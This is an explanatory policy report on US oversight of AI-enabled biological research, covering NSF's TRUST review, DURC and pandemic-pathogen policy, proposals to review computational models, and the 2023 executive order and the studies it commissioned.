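The US National Science Foundation (NSF) has come closer to using grant money to influence AI research. In 2024 it announced TRUST, a process for reviewing the national security risks of research proposals. NSF planned to start with a pilot on quantum research in fiscal year 2025, partly to test how well it could judge such risks. According to Nextgov's *NSF releases new framework for ensuring security in scientific research* (2024), the next phase would extend the process to other key technologies, including AI and machine learning.

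Much of TRUST is about researchers' connections. Stony Brook University's *National Science Foundation (NSF) Research Security Guidance* explains that NSF checks whether applicants have disclosed their appointments, other funding, international collaborations and participation in foreign talent programs. It also checks whether they comply with training and reporting rules. In the only part that resembles DURC review, NSF may consider whether work on a critical or emerging technology raises foreseeable national security concerns that call for further review or safeguards. Like DURC review, TRUST does not cover companies that do not apply for grants.

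### Gain-of-function research and self-improving AI

The online post *Is AI Gain-of-Function research a thing?* asks what abilities a model would need in order to disempower humans. It suggests that building some of these abilities would clearly be gain-of-function research, and asks whether researchers should test them only in very simple systems, such as a grid world, a small simulated environment made of squares. These questions are tentative, but they identify a much smaller group of experiments than the seven rewritten effects do. That group could also include work by safety researchers who deliberately give a model a dangerous ability in order to study it, much as virologists do with pathogens.

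A Washington Examiner column, *On AI, let's not replicate the gain-of-function failures* (2026), also draws a comparison between the experts who supported gain-of-function research and AI developers who do not know where their technology will lead. It treats the pandemic as a product of such research, although Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert report that scientists consider a laboratory origin very unlikely.

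By 2026 much of the debate concerned recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to design better AI. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement?* calls whether to curb it the biggest question for people who want to slow AI development. Institute for Progress' *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* recommends that national AI institutes jointly develop guidelines for managing the risks, and that the United States and China develop their own guidelines and prepare ways to verify compliance. These ideas are also only proposals.

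The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* is working with developers on risk thresholds and procedures for monitoring self-improving AI systems and escalating concerns. Its organizers see broad agreement that these systems need a new kind of oversight, but "no consensus on what that should look like". A threshold for self-improvement would define a kind of AI research by its result, as the seven effects do in biology, but it could still cover a lot of work at companies that routinely use AI to build AI.

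| Feature | Grinbaum and Adomaitis | Brenneis | German committees | NSF's TRUST | Institute for Security and Technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope test | Generative AI research, under seven rewritten effects | AI research, particularly on language | Research in any field that others could misuse | Sensitive technologies, with AI to follow quantum research | AI systems capable of self-improvement |
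| Trigger | None for projects; models undergo testing | An early stage of the research | A researcher's request for advice | A grant proposal | Risk thresholds, still to be set |
| Reviewer | No committee; independent testers for models | Research ethics committees | A local ethics committee | NSF | Not settled |
| Mitigation plan | Testing, data checks, watermarks and shared responsibility | Risk assessment, checklists and pre-registration | Conditions on the work or its publication | Further review or safeguards | Monitoring, escalation and guidance |
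| Enforcement lever | None | Self-governance | None; the opinion is advisory | Control over grants | Not settled |
| Adoption status | Proposed only | Proposed only | Adopted as voluntary guidance | Adopted as a binding condition for grants; proposed only for AI as of 2024 | Proposed only |

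## Proposals to put biological AI models through institutional and funder review

From 2023 to 2025, US officials and biosecurity specialists considered extending the existing review process, in which an investigator notifies the institutional review entity and the funder approves a plan, to some computational biology. This was a more modest change than creating a new review system for all of AI. Most of the argument was about which models to include, whether university committees could assess them, and what to do about companies that take no federal money.

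### The NSABB's advice to wait

In February 2022 NIH asked the NSABB to review the DURC policies and the separate rules for pandemic pathogens. The board's draft report, discussed in January 2023, recommended expanding laboratory review from the 15 listed agents to any human, animal or plant pathogen or toxin, if scientists could reasonably expect the research to produce one of the seven effects. But the board wrote that reviewing bioinformatics, modeling and other in silico research for DURC was "not recommended at this time" (NSABB 2023). It said that researchers and institutions should be aware of the risks of such work and that officials should keep reassessing them.

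NSABB knew that critics considered this a gap. It explained in the full draft that it left the gap open because computer work usually needs a laboratory experiment to confirm it, and the expanded policy would cover many of those experiments. For example, a university team might train a model to predict which mutations would help H5N1 bird flu spread between mammals, so that health agencies know which wild strains to watch. The model may well be wrong, so the team would make some of the mutant viruses to check its predictions, and the IRE would review that experiment.

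Some evidence suggests that models of this kind would need a lot of checking. *RFI Response* (Batalis, 2023) does not discuss in silico research, but it describes a review of nearly 500 publications on experiments that add to or reduce what an organism can do. Almost a third reported both gains and losses. In one study, a mutated virus multiplied faster in cells but caused less disease in mice. If trained virologists cannot reliably predict a mutation's effect, many of a model's predictions will presumably be wrong too.

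The board's reasoning works for a team that tests its own predictions, but less well for one that only publishes its model, because someone else could then do the testing in a laboratory that no institutional review entity (IRE) oversees. The board recommended equivalent oversight for all US research within the policy's scope, whoever funds it. That would help with private laboratories in the US, but not with laboratories abroad that have no US funding or with people who hide their work.

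The board accepted the report unanimously, with modifications. NSABB's minutes record worries about delays, workload and virus surveillance, but no discussion of computational research.

### Which models would need review

In September 2023 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published a request for information on merging and expanding the DURC policies and the pandemic-pathogen rules, known as P3CO. In its Federal Register notice (2023), OSTP asked whether any in silico research should require review and offered a possible two-part definition. The first part covered models that "directly enable the predictive design" of a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential (PEPP), or of a new pathogen or toxin, that someone could build by editing a genome or synthesizing DNA. The second covered datasets that link genetic or protein sequences to measured effects on disease,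 if they were good enough to develop such a model. A reasonable expectation of the outcome would be enough under either part.

The definition identifies a project by what the finished model or dataset would make possible, so it can apply to modeling teams, which have no agent to declare. The bird flu model would probably qualify, and so might a table of laboratory measurements showing how thousands of mutations affect the virus's ability to infect human cells. A general tool for predicting protein shapes probably would not, since it might help with one step in designing a virus without directly enabling the design. These judgments depend heavily on the word "directly", which OSTP did not define.

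In a notice, the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) asked whether a policy for institutions with federal life-sciences funding should also cover in silico research. Presumably, investigators and institutional review entities would have identified the covered models, and funders would have enforced the policy with their usual penalties. The notice included no suggestions for what a risk mitigation plan for a model should contain.

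The Institute for Progress' *Mitigating Risks from Dual-Use Research* (2023) supports the definition and calls the inclusion of in silico experiments "increasingly necessary". The think tank asked that the new policy specify which computational tools are "subject to public accessibility restrictions in line with their security risks". Its example was an algorithm that people could be expected to use to predict a pathogen's virulence or transmissibility, a description that fits the bird flu model well.

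The think tank also wanted officials to reconsider whether developers should release the most advanced biological design tools openly. It pointed out that a single neural network could now model many kinds of biological molecules, and that large language models were making such tools easier to use. This request could also affect the protein-shape tool. It concerns access to finished models, which other groups tried to control directly, more than whether a project should go ahead. The think tank suggested an NSABB study or a regular workshop for experts from industry and universities to work out the details.

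The best-known biosecurity specialists who replied called including models "premature" (Inglesby, Cicero and colleagues, 2023, *Response to OSTP RFI on Policies for Oversight of DURC and P3CO*). The signatories wrote as individuals. They included Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security; Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard; and David Relman of Stanford.

They wanted review of laboratory work to cover every pathogen, arguing that the danger depends on what an experiment produces rather than which organism it starts with. That argument seems to favor reviewing models too, and they agreed that oversight should eventually extend to information that would let someone synthesize a new pandemic pathogen. But they thought there had not yet been time to work out which kinds of information were most dangerous, or how review would affect current research. They also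 understood from the debate at the time that the general-purpose models of 2023 could not yet help create a new pathogen, although many people expected later ones to. They asked the government to study the matter with the NSABB's help and "set a target for making governance and oversight recommendations".

Inglesby and colleagues also objected that it may be hard to know whether someone will misuse a model built for a harmless purpose. This seems a weaker argument, because DURC committees face the same uncertainty about every experiment they review, and nobody expects them to predict misuse. But a model has more possible uses than the result of one experiment, so its risks are harder to judge.

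Several groups worried that the rules would hinder harmless or useful work. Inglesby and colleagues feared that badly designed rules would discourage scientists from replacing riskier experiments with computer studies. MITRE (2023), a nonprofit company that runs research centers for the federal government, warned that an overly broad rule could hinder research into how COVID-19 strains might evolve to evade vaccines and treatments. The University of California's *UC Comments on OSTP's RFI on Proposed Changes to DURC and P3CO* raised similar concerns about computer studies and recommended keeping a clear list instead of a broad test based on risk. A list of agents is easy to apply in a laboratory, but for models someone would have to write a list of capabilities, many of which have both good and bad uses.

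Richard Moulange and Sophie Rose of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, give an example in *Bio x AI*, a collection of six policy proposals from the Federation of American Scientists. A tool that predicts which viral mutations would improve a vaccine's targeting can very likely also find mutations that would help a virus evade the vaccine. No scope test based on capabilities could allow the first use and block the second. The test can only determine which projects a committee reviews, and the committee would still have to weigh the benefits against the risks.

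### Who would assess them

Another reason for waiting, according to Inglesby and colleagues, was that university biosafety committees did not oversee in silico work. MITRE observed that even for pathogens, some institutions have whole departments with the right expertise while others rely on one person. That person may know how to contain bird flu but not how to assess what a model trained on flu sequences can do.

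The replies to OSTP proposed several ways to help weaker committees, mostly with laboratory research in mind. Inglesby and colleagues suggested a central committee that institutions could use under contract. MITRE suggested that institutions send doubtful cases straight to the funder, and write a safety plan only if the funder decided the work was both risky and necessary. The Institute for Progress wanted an online questionnaire modeled on the Dual-Use Quickscan, a tool from the Netherlands Biosecurity Office, along with an NIH help desk and spot audits of committees. Any of these could spare a small college from recruiting its own machine learning expert, if the central committee, the funder or the help desk had one.

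Also in the FAS collection, Oliver Crook, a machine learning researcher at Oxford, made the most complete proposal for reviewing models inside institutions. Each institution working on AI-enabled biology would elect a "small internally-led, cross-disciplinary committee". Developers would submit a checklist to the committee once each during research, development and deployment. They would report the model's size, computing power, training data and intended use, along with any potential for misuse they had noticed and anything they had done about it. NIH would lead the drafting of the checklist, in consultation with developers, publishers, private funders and nonprofits.

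The bird flu team would therefore tell the committee about its data and purpose early on, then return when it had a working model and again when it wanted to share the model. The later visits would let the committee consider abilities nobody had predicted at the start. The committee would make recommendations, and if it could not evaluate the benefits or the outcome was largely unpredictable, it would work with the team to change the plan.

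NIH and the funders would receive each checklist, signed by the institution. The checklist would become public when the project ended, and the committee would publish the proceedings of its meetings, as biosafety committees do. Crook hoped that outsiders would scrutinize the models and raise concerns. But a checklist that describes a model's potential for misuse could also help a malicious reader choose which model to download. Crook made an exception for sensitive intellectual property but did not mention one for dangerous information.

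To limit the workload, the committee would consider only models that met the specifications in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI or that counted as DURC. The DURC condition would have added very few models, because the DURC policies then in force applied only to research with a listed agent.

Crook estimated that the scheme would cost $5 million: $1.5 million for a director and staff at NIH, $1 million for outreach to institutions, $1.5 million for grants to people who would audit the checklists and committees, and $1 million for evaluating the scheme as the technology changed. Crook argued that it could grow easily because practitioners would do most of the work once the checklists existed. This would limit the government's costs but give researchers and committee members more work. Crook called the scheme self-governance and proposed no penalty for ignoring the committee, although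 a funder that saw a worrying checklist could presumably act on it.

A committee would still rely on what developers chose to tell it. Moulange and Rose found no public evidence that anyone had tested biological AI models for dangerous capabilities, though some companies had begun testing their large language models. They wanted the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security to develop such tests, at a cost of $2 million to start and $2 million a year until 2030, plus $10 million a year for a secure environment for trying them out. Government experts would evaluate models before release, and the results would help officials decide what to regulate. Moulange and Rose did not propose a role for IREs or any penalty, but their tests could give an IRE evidence beyond the developers' own account.

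### Companies without federal grants

MITRE doubted that the DURC policy could reach the companies that develop AI, because many of them receive no federal money for research or product development, and the private sector has no equivalent of a university's institutional review board. MITRE accepted that a small number of in silico studies may need oversight, and thought that reviewing a few of them under the DURC policy would help officials learn what counts as risky. But it concluded that the issues were complex enough to "warrant their own policy process", with AI developers taking part.

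Inglesby and colleagues wanted the government to issue formal regulations for laboratory research, though not for models, that would cover every US institution, with or without federal funding. They cited the rules on human subjects as a possible precedent, and preferred regulations to voluntary guidance because of the scale of the potential harm. Officials would first have to find the right legal basis. The same approach could in principle extend to AI companies, but nobody who replied to OSTP worked out how.

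Even a regulation of this kind would not cover work done abroad. Samuel Curtis of The Future Society, another contributor to the FAS collection, points out that academics worldwide build and use biological design tools. Rosetta, one of the most popular software packages, comes from a consortium of more than 100 principal investigators on five continents. An American IRE could review its own professor's contribution but would have no authority over the rest.

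Tessa Alexanian, a biosecurity specialist, proposes in the same collection that review take place when automated laboratories turn a design into a living thing. These laboratories include "cloud labs", where customers run experiments remotely. OSTP would lead the drafting of guidance on when an automated protocol needs an extra review for dual-use risks, and Alexanian writes that "the categories of experiments in the DURC policy provide a starting point". Staff at these laboratories typically check protocols already to avoid running experiments that fail, and the extra review would build on those checks.

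The laboratories would also verify their customers' identities and ask for proof of a legitimate purpose when the work looked sensitive. They would sequence the DNA of any organism a customer sent in to confirm its label. Where a machine designs and runs its own experiments, staff would screen the resulting organisms after a certain number of rounds. If an AI system ordered a worrying DNA sequence, a person might have to approve the order.

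Like the NSABB, Alexanian relied on the laboratory stage to catch dangerous designs. But the check would not depend on whether the customer had a grant, so it could stop a company that designed a virus on its own computers and wanted to pay someone else to make it. It would miss a company that made the virus in its own laboratory. Alexanian expected the guidance to be voluntary at first. The precedent was nucleic acid synthesis screening. The government issued voluntary guidance, let companies try it out, and eventually required federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that followed a version of it.

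### Calls for expert groups

Chaudhry and Klein (2024), in *Chemical & Biological Weapons and Artificial Intelligence*, repeated the call to bring AI into DURC review. Writing for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, they asked the government to add "explicit provisions for the use of AI" to its rules on biological and chemical research that others could misuse. They also wanted the NSABB and several federal agencies to set up working groups with experts in both AI and biosecurity. Their request to cover chemical research goes beyond the DURC policies, which cover toxins but not chemical weapons in general.

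Chaudhry and Klein argued that officials had written most of the existing rules before the recent advances in AI. This is true of the 2012 and 2014 policies, but the NSABB had considered in silico research only a year earlier and advised against reviewing it. Chaudhry and Klein did not respond to the board's argument that laboratory review would catch most of the danger. They also did not say which projects the new provisions should cover, what would start a review or what safeguards would follow, so their proposal seems to leave the design of a scheme to others.

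The government's 2024 policy used wording close to OSTP's definition of risky models, according to a National Academies presentation, but only in voluntary guidance.

The NSABB did form the kind of group that Chaudhry and Klein had asked for. The NSABB's *Working Group on in silico Research and Computational Models Roster* (2025) lists 12 people, including computer scientists from the University of Washington and Virginia Tech. Three of the 12, including the co-chair Rachel Levinson, had attended the 2023 meeting where the board unanimously accepted the advice to wait.

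In April 2025 the National Academies held an NSF-funded workshop on the benefits and risks of publishing computational biology research. They said it was needed because the frameworks for DURC and PEPPs focus on physical laboratory work and "do not effectively inform" assessments of computational studies.

| Feature | OSTP's 2023 definition | Institute for Progress | Crook | Alexanian | Chaudhry and Klein |
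|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope test | Models that directly enable the design of dangerous pathogens or toxins, and datasets for building them | OSTP's definition, plus a list of restricted tools | Biological AI models that meet the executive order's specifications or count as DURC | Experiments in automated laboratories, starting from the DURC categories | Use of AI in dual-use biological and chemical research |
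| Trigger | A reasonable expectation of such a model or dataset | The same, with attention to public release | A checklist at each of three stages | A customer's order or an automated protocol | Not specified |
| Reviewer | Presumably the IRE and the funder | The institution, with help from NIH | A new committee at each institution | The laboratory's staff | Not specified; expert working groups would advise |
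| Mitigation plan | Not specified | Limits on public access | Changes to the project's plan | Customer checks, DNA sequencing and human approval | Not specified |
| Enforcement lever | Presumably loss of federal funding | Federal funding conditions | None | None at first; later, perhaps, a purchasing rule for funded researchers | Not specified |
| Adoption status | Proposed only in 2023; similar wording adopted as voluntary guidance in 2024 | Proposed only | Proposed only | Proposed only | Proposed only |

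## The 2024 US policy's voluntary guidance on computational research

In 2023 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) asked whether review should extend to in silico research. It answered in May 2024, in section 6.2.2 of the U.S. government's new policy on DURC and pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential (PEPPs). The section is a single paragraph that encourages but does not require institutions to oversee some computational work, including work that uses AI.

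### Which models the paragraph covers

The guidance applies to research, regardless of who funds it, that could produce dual-use computational models "directly enabling the design" of a PEPP or of a novel biological agent or toxin.

The wording is close to the definition that OSTP suggested in 2023, with two differences. The earlier version covered research only if people reasonably expected it to produce a dangerous model. The 2024 paragraph covers research that "could" lead to one, so it arguably includes research with only a remote chance of doing so, which the policy excludes for laboratory work. The earlier version also covered datasets good enough to train a dangerous model, whereas the 2024 paragraph mentions datasets only as something to share carefully. The 2024 paragraph would therefore not cover a laboratory that only measured the effects of flu mutations, even if its results were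 exactly what a modeling team needed.

OSTP still did not define "directly", but it gave examples in the U.S. Government's *Implementation Guidance for the United States Government Policy for Oversight* (2024), a companion document for scientists and committees. The examples are tools designed to predict which genetic or protein changes would make a pandemic pathogen more virulent, more transmissible or better able to escape antibodies. The model of H5N1 bird flu mutations clearly fits. A general tool for predicting protein shapes does not, because it was not designed for that purpose. But the guidance also extends to other tools that "appear to have comparable risks", so a committee could argue either way about the protein tool.

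Officials included models that predict antibody escape among the guidance's examples, with no exception for vaccine work, even though these models are useful in the COVID-19 research that MITRE had wanted to protect. The burden on a vaccine team may still be small, because the review is voluntary and can end in full publication.

The words "novel biological agent or toxin" cause more problems. The policy's definition of a biological agent includes agents that harm any living thing, so a literal reading covers new bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria and that researchers study as an alternative to antibiotics. A model for making the anthrax bacterium resistant to drugs might not be covered. Anthrax does not spread widely from person to person, so the resistant strain would not be a PEPP, and it is unclear whether an altered strain of a known bacterium counts as novel. Making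 the same change in a laboratory would be one of the nine outcomes that call for review.

### Whether to do the research, and how to share it

An institution that follows the guidance weighs a project's benefits and risks and decides whether the research should happen at all. It makes this decision alone unless it chooses to consult the federal funder. This gives it more responsibility than it has for laboratory experiments, where the funder must also agree that the benefits justify the risks.

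The guidance offers little help specific to models. Researchers can use the questions it recommends for laboratory projects, and officials acknowledged that best practices for computational work were still being developed. Some of the general questions about publication transfer well, including how much of the information is already public, who would benefit from it and who would bear the risk, and whether it would be easier to use for surveillance and treatments than for causing harm.

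A committee should also consider the dangerous experiments that a model could replace. When departments review laboratory research on PEPPs, they look for safer methods, and a computer model may be one. If a committee turned down the H5N1 model, the team might have to make and test more viruses. Inglesby and colleagues raised a similar concern in their reply to OSTP.

If the research goes ahead, the institution should develop a risk mitigation plan "as appropriate", covering how to share the results and datasets. A plan for a laboratory also has to deal with containment, but for a model, sharing is most of the problem. The guidance lists options that range from publishing everything to publishing nothing. The H5N1 team could:

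- publish its work in full, perhaps with an explanation of its value to public health;
- describe the method but leave out the most worrying mutations;
- give the model only to people who apply for access;
- share it with a few named health agencies;
- keep it private, or delay publication until an agreed condition has made the risk much lower.

The U.S. Government also suggests that researchers talk to their institution's security and information technology offices. This is sensible because a team that withholds a model must still protect it from theft.

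Neither document specifies when the review should take place. Deciding whether to do the research makes sense only before it starts, but the team may not know how well a model works until they have trained it. Crook's proposal dealt with this by having developers return to the committee at three stages. The policy does contain a general principle that life-sciences research needs evaluation from start to finish, which a careful committee could also apply to models.

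### Outside the policy's scope

Section 6.2.2 is in a part of the policy headed "Research Outside of Policy Scope". Institutions may extend their oversight to fields that converge with biology, but under the opening paragraph of that part, any such extension "would not be subject to oversight requirements". The guidance states more directly that the policy's scope "does not cover in silico research".

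The guidance on computational research is voluntary, so none of the enforcement measures in the rest of the policy apply to it. For covered laboratory research, the 2024 policy kept the funding penalties and the requirement for an approved plan. Institutions must also certify compliance when they apply for funding, give a formal assurance every year, and report any noncompliance within 30 days of learning of it. Agencies report to the White House each year on the covered projects they fund.

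None of this applies to a model. A university that never reviews its computational research can still truthfully certify that it complies with the policy. If a university's committee advises against a computational project and the researcher continues anyway, the policy doesn't require the university to tell anyone.

The policy's voluntary advice on models is weaker than its voluntary advice on pathogens that it does not cover. For those pathogens, the institution's plan should provide for telling the funder if the work unexpectedly becomes covered research, but the advice on models has no equivalent provision. The NSABB's safeguard remains, since the ordinary rules would apply if the H5N1 team made one of its predicted viruses.

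The guidance applies "regardless of funding source," but it does not solve the problem of companies that take no federal money, because it is voluntary for them and for universities alike. The government said it would consider other ways to promote oversight at institutions without federal life-sciences funding.

| Feature | Covered laboratory research | In silico research under section 6.2.2 |
|---|---|---|
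| Scope test | Listed agents and outcomes that meet the DURC definition, or research that could create or use a PEPP | Research that could produce models directly enabling the design of a PEPP or a novel agent or toxin |
| Trigger | The investigator's own assessment, from the proposal stage onward | Not specified |
| Reviewer | The institutional review entity (IRE), then the funder, and a department-level panel for PEPPs | The institution; the funder only if someone consults it |
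| Mitigation plan | A written plan that the funder approves before the experiments begin | A decision on whether to proceed and, as appropriate, a plan for sharing results and datasets |
| Enforcement lever | Loss of federal life-sciences funding | None |
| Adoption status in May 2024 | Issued as a binding condition, to start a year later | Adopted as voluntary guidance |

### How universities prepared

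Universities had a year to prepare, and those that described their plans concentrated on laboratories. *Category 1 and Category 2 Research* (Bohn, Betteken and colleagues, 2025), a COGR session for research administrators, described preparations at Cornell, Penn State and Texas A&M. Cornell had found 22 research groups with relevant agents. Penn State had identified eight projects, half without federal funding, and planned to review both kinds. Texas A&M asked its scientists about all their research with biohazardous materials, regardless of who funded it. Those questions would not apply to a modeling team, which has no such materials.

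Cornell's draft questionnaire comes closer to covering models, apparently by accident. Its first questions are about listed agents and experimental outcomes, and its last is whether someone could directly misapply the knowledge or technology that the research produces. The form directs people to the review committee only if they answered yes to an earlier question, and tells them they are probably not covered only if they answered no to everything. The H5N1 modelers might well answer yes to the last question alone, in which case they would get no instruction.

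Sherry Bohn, the president of the biosafety association ABSA International, worried that cautious university leaders might make the voluntary parts of the policy compulsory and demand review of all genetic-engineering work and all work at the second of the four biosafety levels. Biosafety committees were already hard to staff, so they would probably not volunteer to assess software as well.

The University of California likewise drafted a policy for research "with biological agents or toxins". Even with that limit, reviewers found it hard to tell which researchers and activities the policy affected, according to the university's Academic Senate.

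Biosafety staff elsewhere had similar complaints about the federal text. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) reports on an October 2024 workshop with 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers. One participant asked how anyone was supposed to define "directly" in "directly misapplied", a phrase from the older definition of DURC. Section 6.2.2 uses the same word to define which models it covers. Several participants did not know what a mitigation plan should contain, even for laboratory work. Such a plan might involve canceling the work, changing the organism or restricting publication. Another participant pointed out that a list of agents gives people some guidance but can also make everything off the list seem automatically acceptable.

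Some participants said their institutions had delayed planning until the funding agencies issued instructions. The plans NIH (2025) published that January covered only the two categories of laboratory research. NIH did not ask its grantees to follow the advice on models as well, though it could have.

### Whether the policy took effect

The policy's effective date was May 6, 2025. On May 5, the president signed an executive order directing OSTP to revise or replace the policy within 120 days. Accounts of the result conflict. Gillum and colleagues write that the president rescinded the policy, while the University of Nebraska–Lincoln described the order as halting the policy's implementation. Texas Tech University, on its *DURC and PEPP Compliance* page, treats the policy as effective from May 6 and tells researchers that the university must review their work under it.

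NIH and the Department of Agriculture both withdrew their own arrangements for applying the policy, but neither announced that the policy itself had ended, and both expected OSTP to revise or replace it. NIH had planned to start collecting the new paperwork from applicants and grantees on May 6, 2025. In its *Implementation Update* (2025), issued the next day, NIH announced that the executive order superseded "NIH's implementation" of the policy, and it rescinded its January notice. The Department of Agriculture's *Notice*, issued that June, uses nearly the same language.

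The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) gives the same account of the order and adds that only NIH had issued instructions by May 9.

The order did not rescind the policy. The text was unchanged on its effective date and formally remained in place until the government replaced it in July 2026, more than ten months after the order's deadline. But in practice, NIH's requirements applied for at most one day. NIH does not seem to have thought they applied even then, since it was still calling the policy "proposed" on May 7.

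The position at other funders was less clear. According to UCSB's *Impact of EO on DURC-PEPP Policy Implementation*, the University of California told its campuses to keep following the university's version of the policy for any agency that had not rescinded its implementation, so some review under the 2024 rules may have continued. It is also unclear which rules applied to ordinary DURC at NIH in the meantime. The 2024 policy was supposed to supersede the 2012 and 2014 policies, and neither NIH nor USDA said in its notice whether the older policies were back in force. Both agencies concentrated on pausing research that makes infectious agents or toxins more dangerous.

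For computational research, the confusion changed very little. NIH's January notice had placed no duty on modelers, so its rescission did not change their obligations. Institutions could have followed section 6.2.2 throughout, because it did not depend on a funder's instructions. But they had little reason to build a new process around a paragraph of advice when the government had already promised to revise or replace the document containing it. The July 2026 policy superseded all earlier US policies on DURC and pandemic pathogens, according to Colorado State University's *Institutional Review Entity (IRE)* page. This withdrew section 6.2.2 after a little over two years as voluntary guidance.

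## What the 2023 executive order and the 2024 security memorandum asked for, and what they produced

The federal government's work on AI and biology went beyond Section 6.2.2. President Biden's 2023 executive order and 2024 national security memorandum covered AI in general, but each had several paragraphs on biological risks. In those paragraphs, he mostly told agencies to study the subject, consult outsiders and write guidance.

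President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* on October 30, 2023. Section 4.4(a), its main passage on AI and biological weapons, commissioned two studies but does not mention the DURC policies, and the order did not extend DURC review to AI. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before the second study came out.

### A reporting rule for large models

In section 4.2 of the 2023 order, Biden told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing potential "dual-use foundation models". These are models trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, such as making it much easier for non-experts to design or produce biological weapons. "Dual-use" here describes a model's abilities, whereas in "dual-use research of concern" it describes the results of a research project.

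The 2023 executive order's reporting rule applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. Companies had to report their training plans, the security of their models and the results of any red-teaming, but they did not need approval to train a model.

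The computing threshold is easier to apply than the word "directly" in section 6.2.2, because a team can estimate its computing needs before it starts. But computing power is a poor guide to danger. The university team with the H5N1 bird flu model would probably have stayed well below the threshold, and it would not have had to report anyway, because the rule on models applied to companies. DURC review, by contrast, does not cover companies without federal grants.

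### The Homeland Security report

In section 4.4(a) of the 2023 executive order, Biden gave the Department of Homeland Security 180 days to assess how people could misuse AI to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The department also had to say which types of model posed a risk and recommend ways of overseeing their "training, deployment, publication, or use". It could have recommended a review before training starts, similar to the review of research in the DURC system.

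The department's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office finished its report in April 2024 and released it in June. According to Nextgov's *DHS report details AI's potential to amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024), the office found that wider use of AI, combined with known weaknesses in chemical and biological security rules, could make dangerous research outcomes, intended or not, more likely. Attackers would still need a laboratory, but cloud labs might let them work remotely and perhaps anonymously. The office was also aware that, as Axios' *DHS* (2024) reports, some of the chemical and biological models of the time had high failure rates, produced false information or raised doubts about their data.

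The recommendations covered all four stages Biden had listed. FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges* describes most of them. For training, the office wanted criteria for removing or protecting sensitive data, such as sequences associated with pathogenicity or toxicity, in public databases that developers could use. For publication, it proposed "granular release practices" for source code and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), which would presumably let a developer publish some parts and withhold others.

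Outside testers would examine models under a standard framework before deployment, and there would be a system for reporting hazards after release. Evaluators of large language models would have a set of questions and a threshold for "unacceptably dangerous responses". Suppliers of high-risk tools and services would verify their customers' identities to control use.

For the H5N1 team, this could have meant losing some of its training data, publishing its code without the weights, and checking the identity of anyone who asked for the model. None of the recommendations that FedScoop and Nextgov describe would have required a committee to decide whether the team should build the model.

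The office did suggest one role inside the institution, recommending that biological laboratories consider appointing an official to "safeguard the digital-to-physical frontier", where a computer design becomes a real molecule or organism. This official could stop a dangerous design before the laboratory made it. DURC committees could already do this when a design involved a listed agent, so the new role would have mattered most for designs without one.

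Nextgov notes that the findings were not enforceable. Mary Ellen Callahan, the assistant secretary who led the office, told FedScoop that both the president and her department's secretary had said AI regulation might not be effective because it reacts to problems that have already passed. She preferred to adapt existing arrangements rather than create new rules, and suggested encouraging journals with large stores of biological and chemical research to tighten access to it. Yet Biden's order had explicitly asked for recommendations on regulation, and her office considered the lack of an overarching legal framework for AI research one of the main challenges.

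### What biological models could design

For the second study, the Defense Department had 120 days to sign a contract with the National Academies, not to finish the study. The National Academies published *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* in March 2025, less than two months after Trump revoked the order.

The study considered only tools trained on biological data, not general-purpose chatbots, and used no classified information, so its findings cannot establish whether a large language model would help someone carry out an attack. It assessed how much biological AI models add to what people could already do, and examined three kinds of design, from simple to complex.

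- **Toxins.** Existing tools could design new toxins and redesign known ones. The committee expected any harm to be local, not on the scale of an epidemic.
- **Changes to known pathogens.** Some tools might predict specific features related to virulence. They lacked enough data, however, and had trouble modeling the networks of interactions and evolutionary pressures that affect how a pathogen behaves.
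- **New viruses.** No available tool could design a virus from scratch, and the committee knew of no dataset that could train one to do so.

The last finding was soon out of date. In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford announced that they had used AI models trained on genomes to design working bacteriophages, which infect only bacteria. They started from a well-studied natural phage, so they did not design the viruses entirely from scratch, and designing a virus that infects people is much harder.

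Based on these findings, the H5N1 model would have been of limited use to an attacker in early 2025. It might have predicted how a mutation changes one viral protein, but it would not have reliably predicted whether the whole virus would spread. That supports the NSABB's argument that someone would have to make the mutant viruses to find out which predictions were right.

The National Academies committee likewise held that a design poses no biological threat until somebody produces it, and viruses remained difficult to produce. Toxins are much easier, because a single protein is simpler to make than a virus. The committee also warned that redesigned toxins might evade nucleic acid synthesis screening, the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. Laboratory controls were therefore weakest for the designs that AI could already generate, although these also had the least potential for widespread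 harm.

### A watch list instead of a review

The committee made seven recommendations. Six are for more research, funding, partnerships or data, and only one is mainly about watching for dangerous models. In that one, the committee recommended that the Defense Department and the AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department body that tested AI models, develop an "if-then" strategy. Officials would monitor datasets and models for agreed signs of danger and assess the risk when one appeared.

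The National Academies say, for example, that if researchers establish clear links between viral sequences and measures of virulence, officials should test whether AI models can predict or design virulence. They also say that if someone builds a model that can predictably generate a new virus able to replicate, officials should assess the risk that people will use it to develop a bioweapon.

An if-then assessment would begin when a dataset or ability appeared anywhere in the field, whereas DURC review depends on an investigator giving notice. It could therefore include work by companies and foreign laboratories that never submit anything to an American committee. However, officials would often start only after the dataset or model existed, and perhaps after its developers had published it.

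Datasets matter more in this scheme than in section 6.2.2 because the committee considered good data the leading indicator of a new AI capability. A table showing how thousands of flu mutations affect infection could therefore prompt an assessment before anyone had trained a model on it. But the committee left others to set the thresholds and did not specify what a developer would have to do if an assessment found a serious risk.

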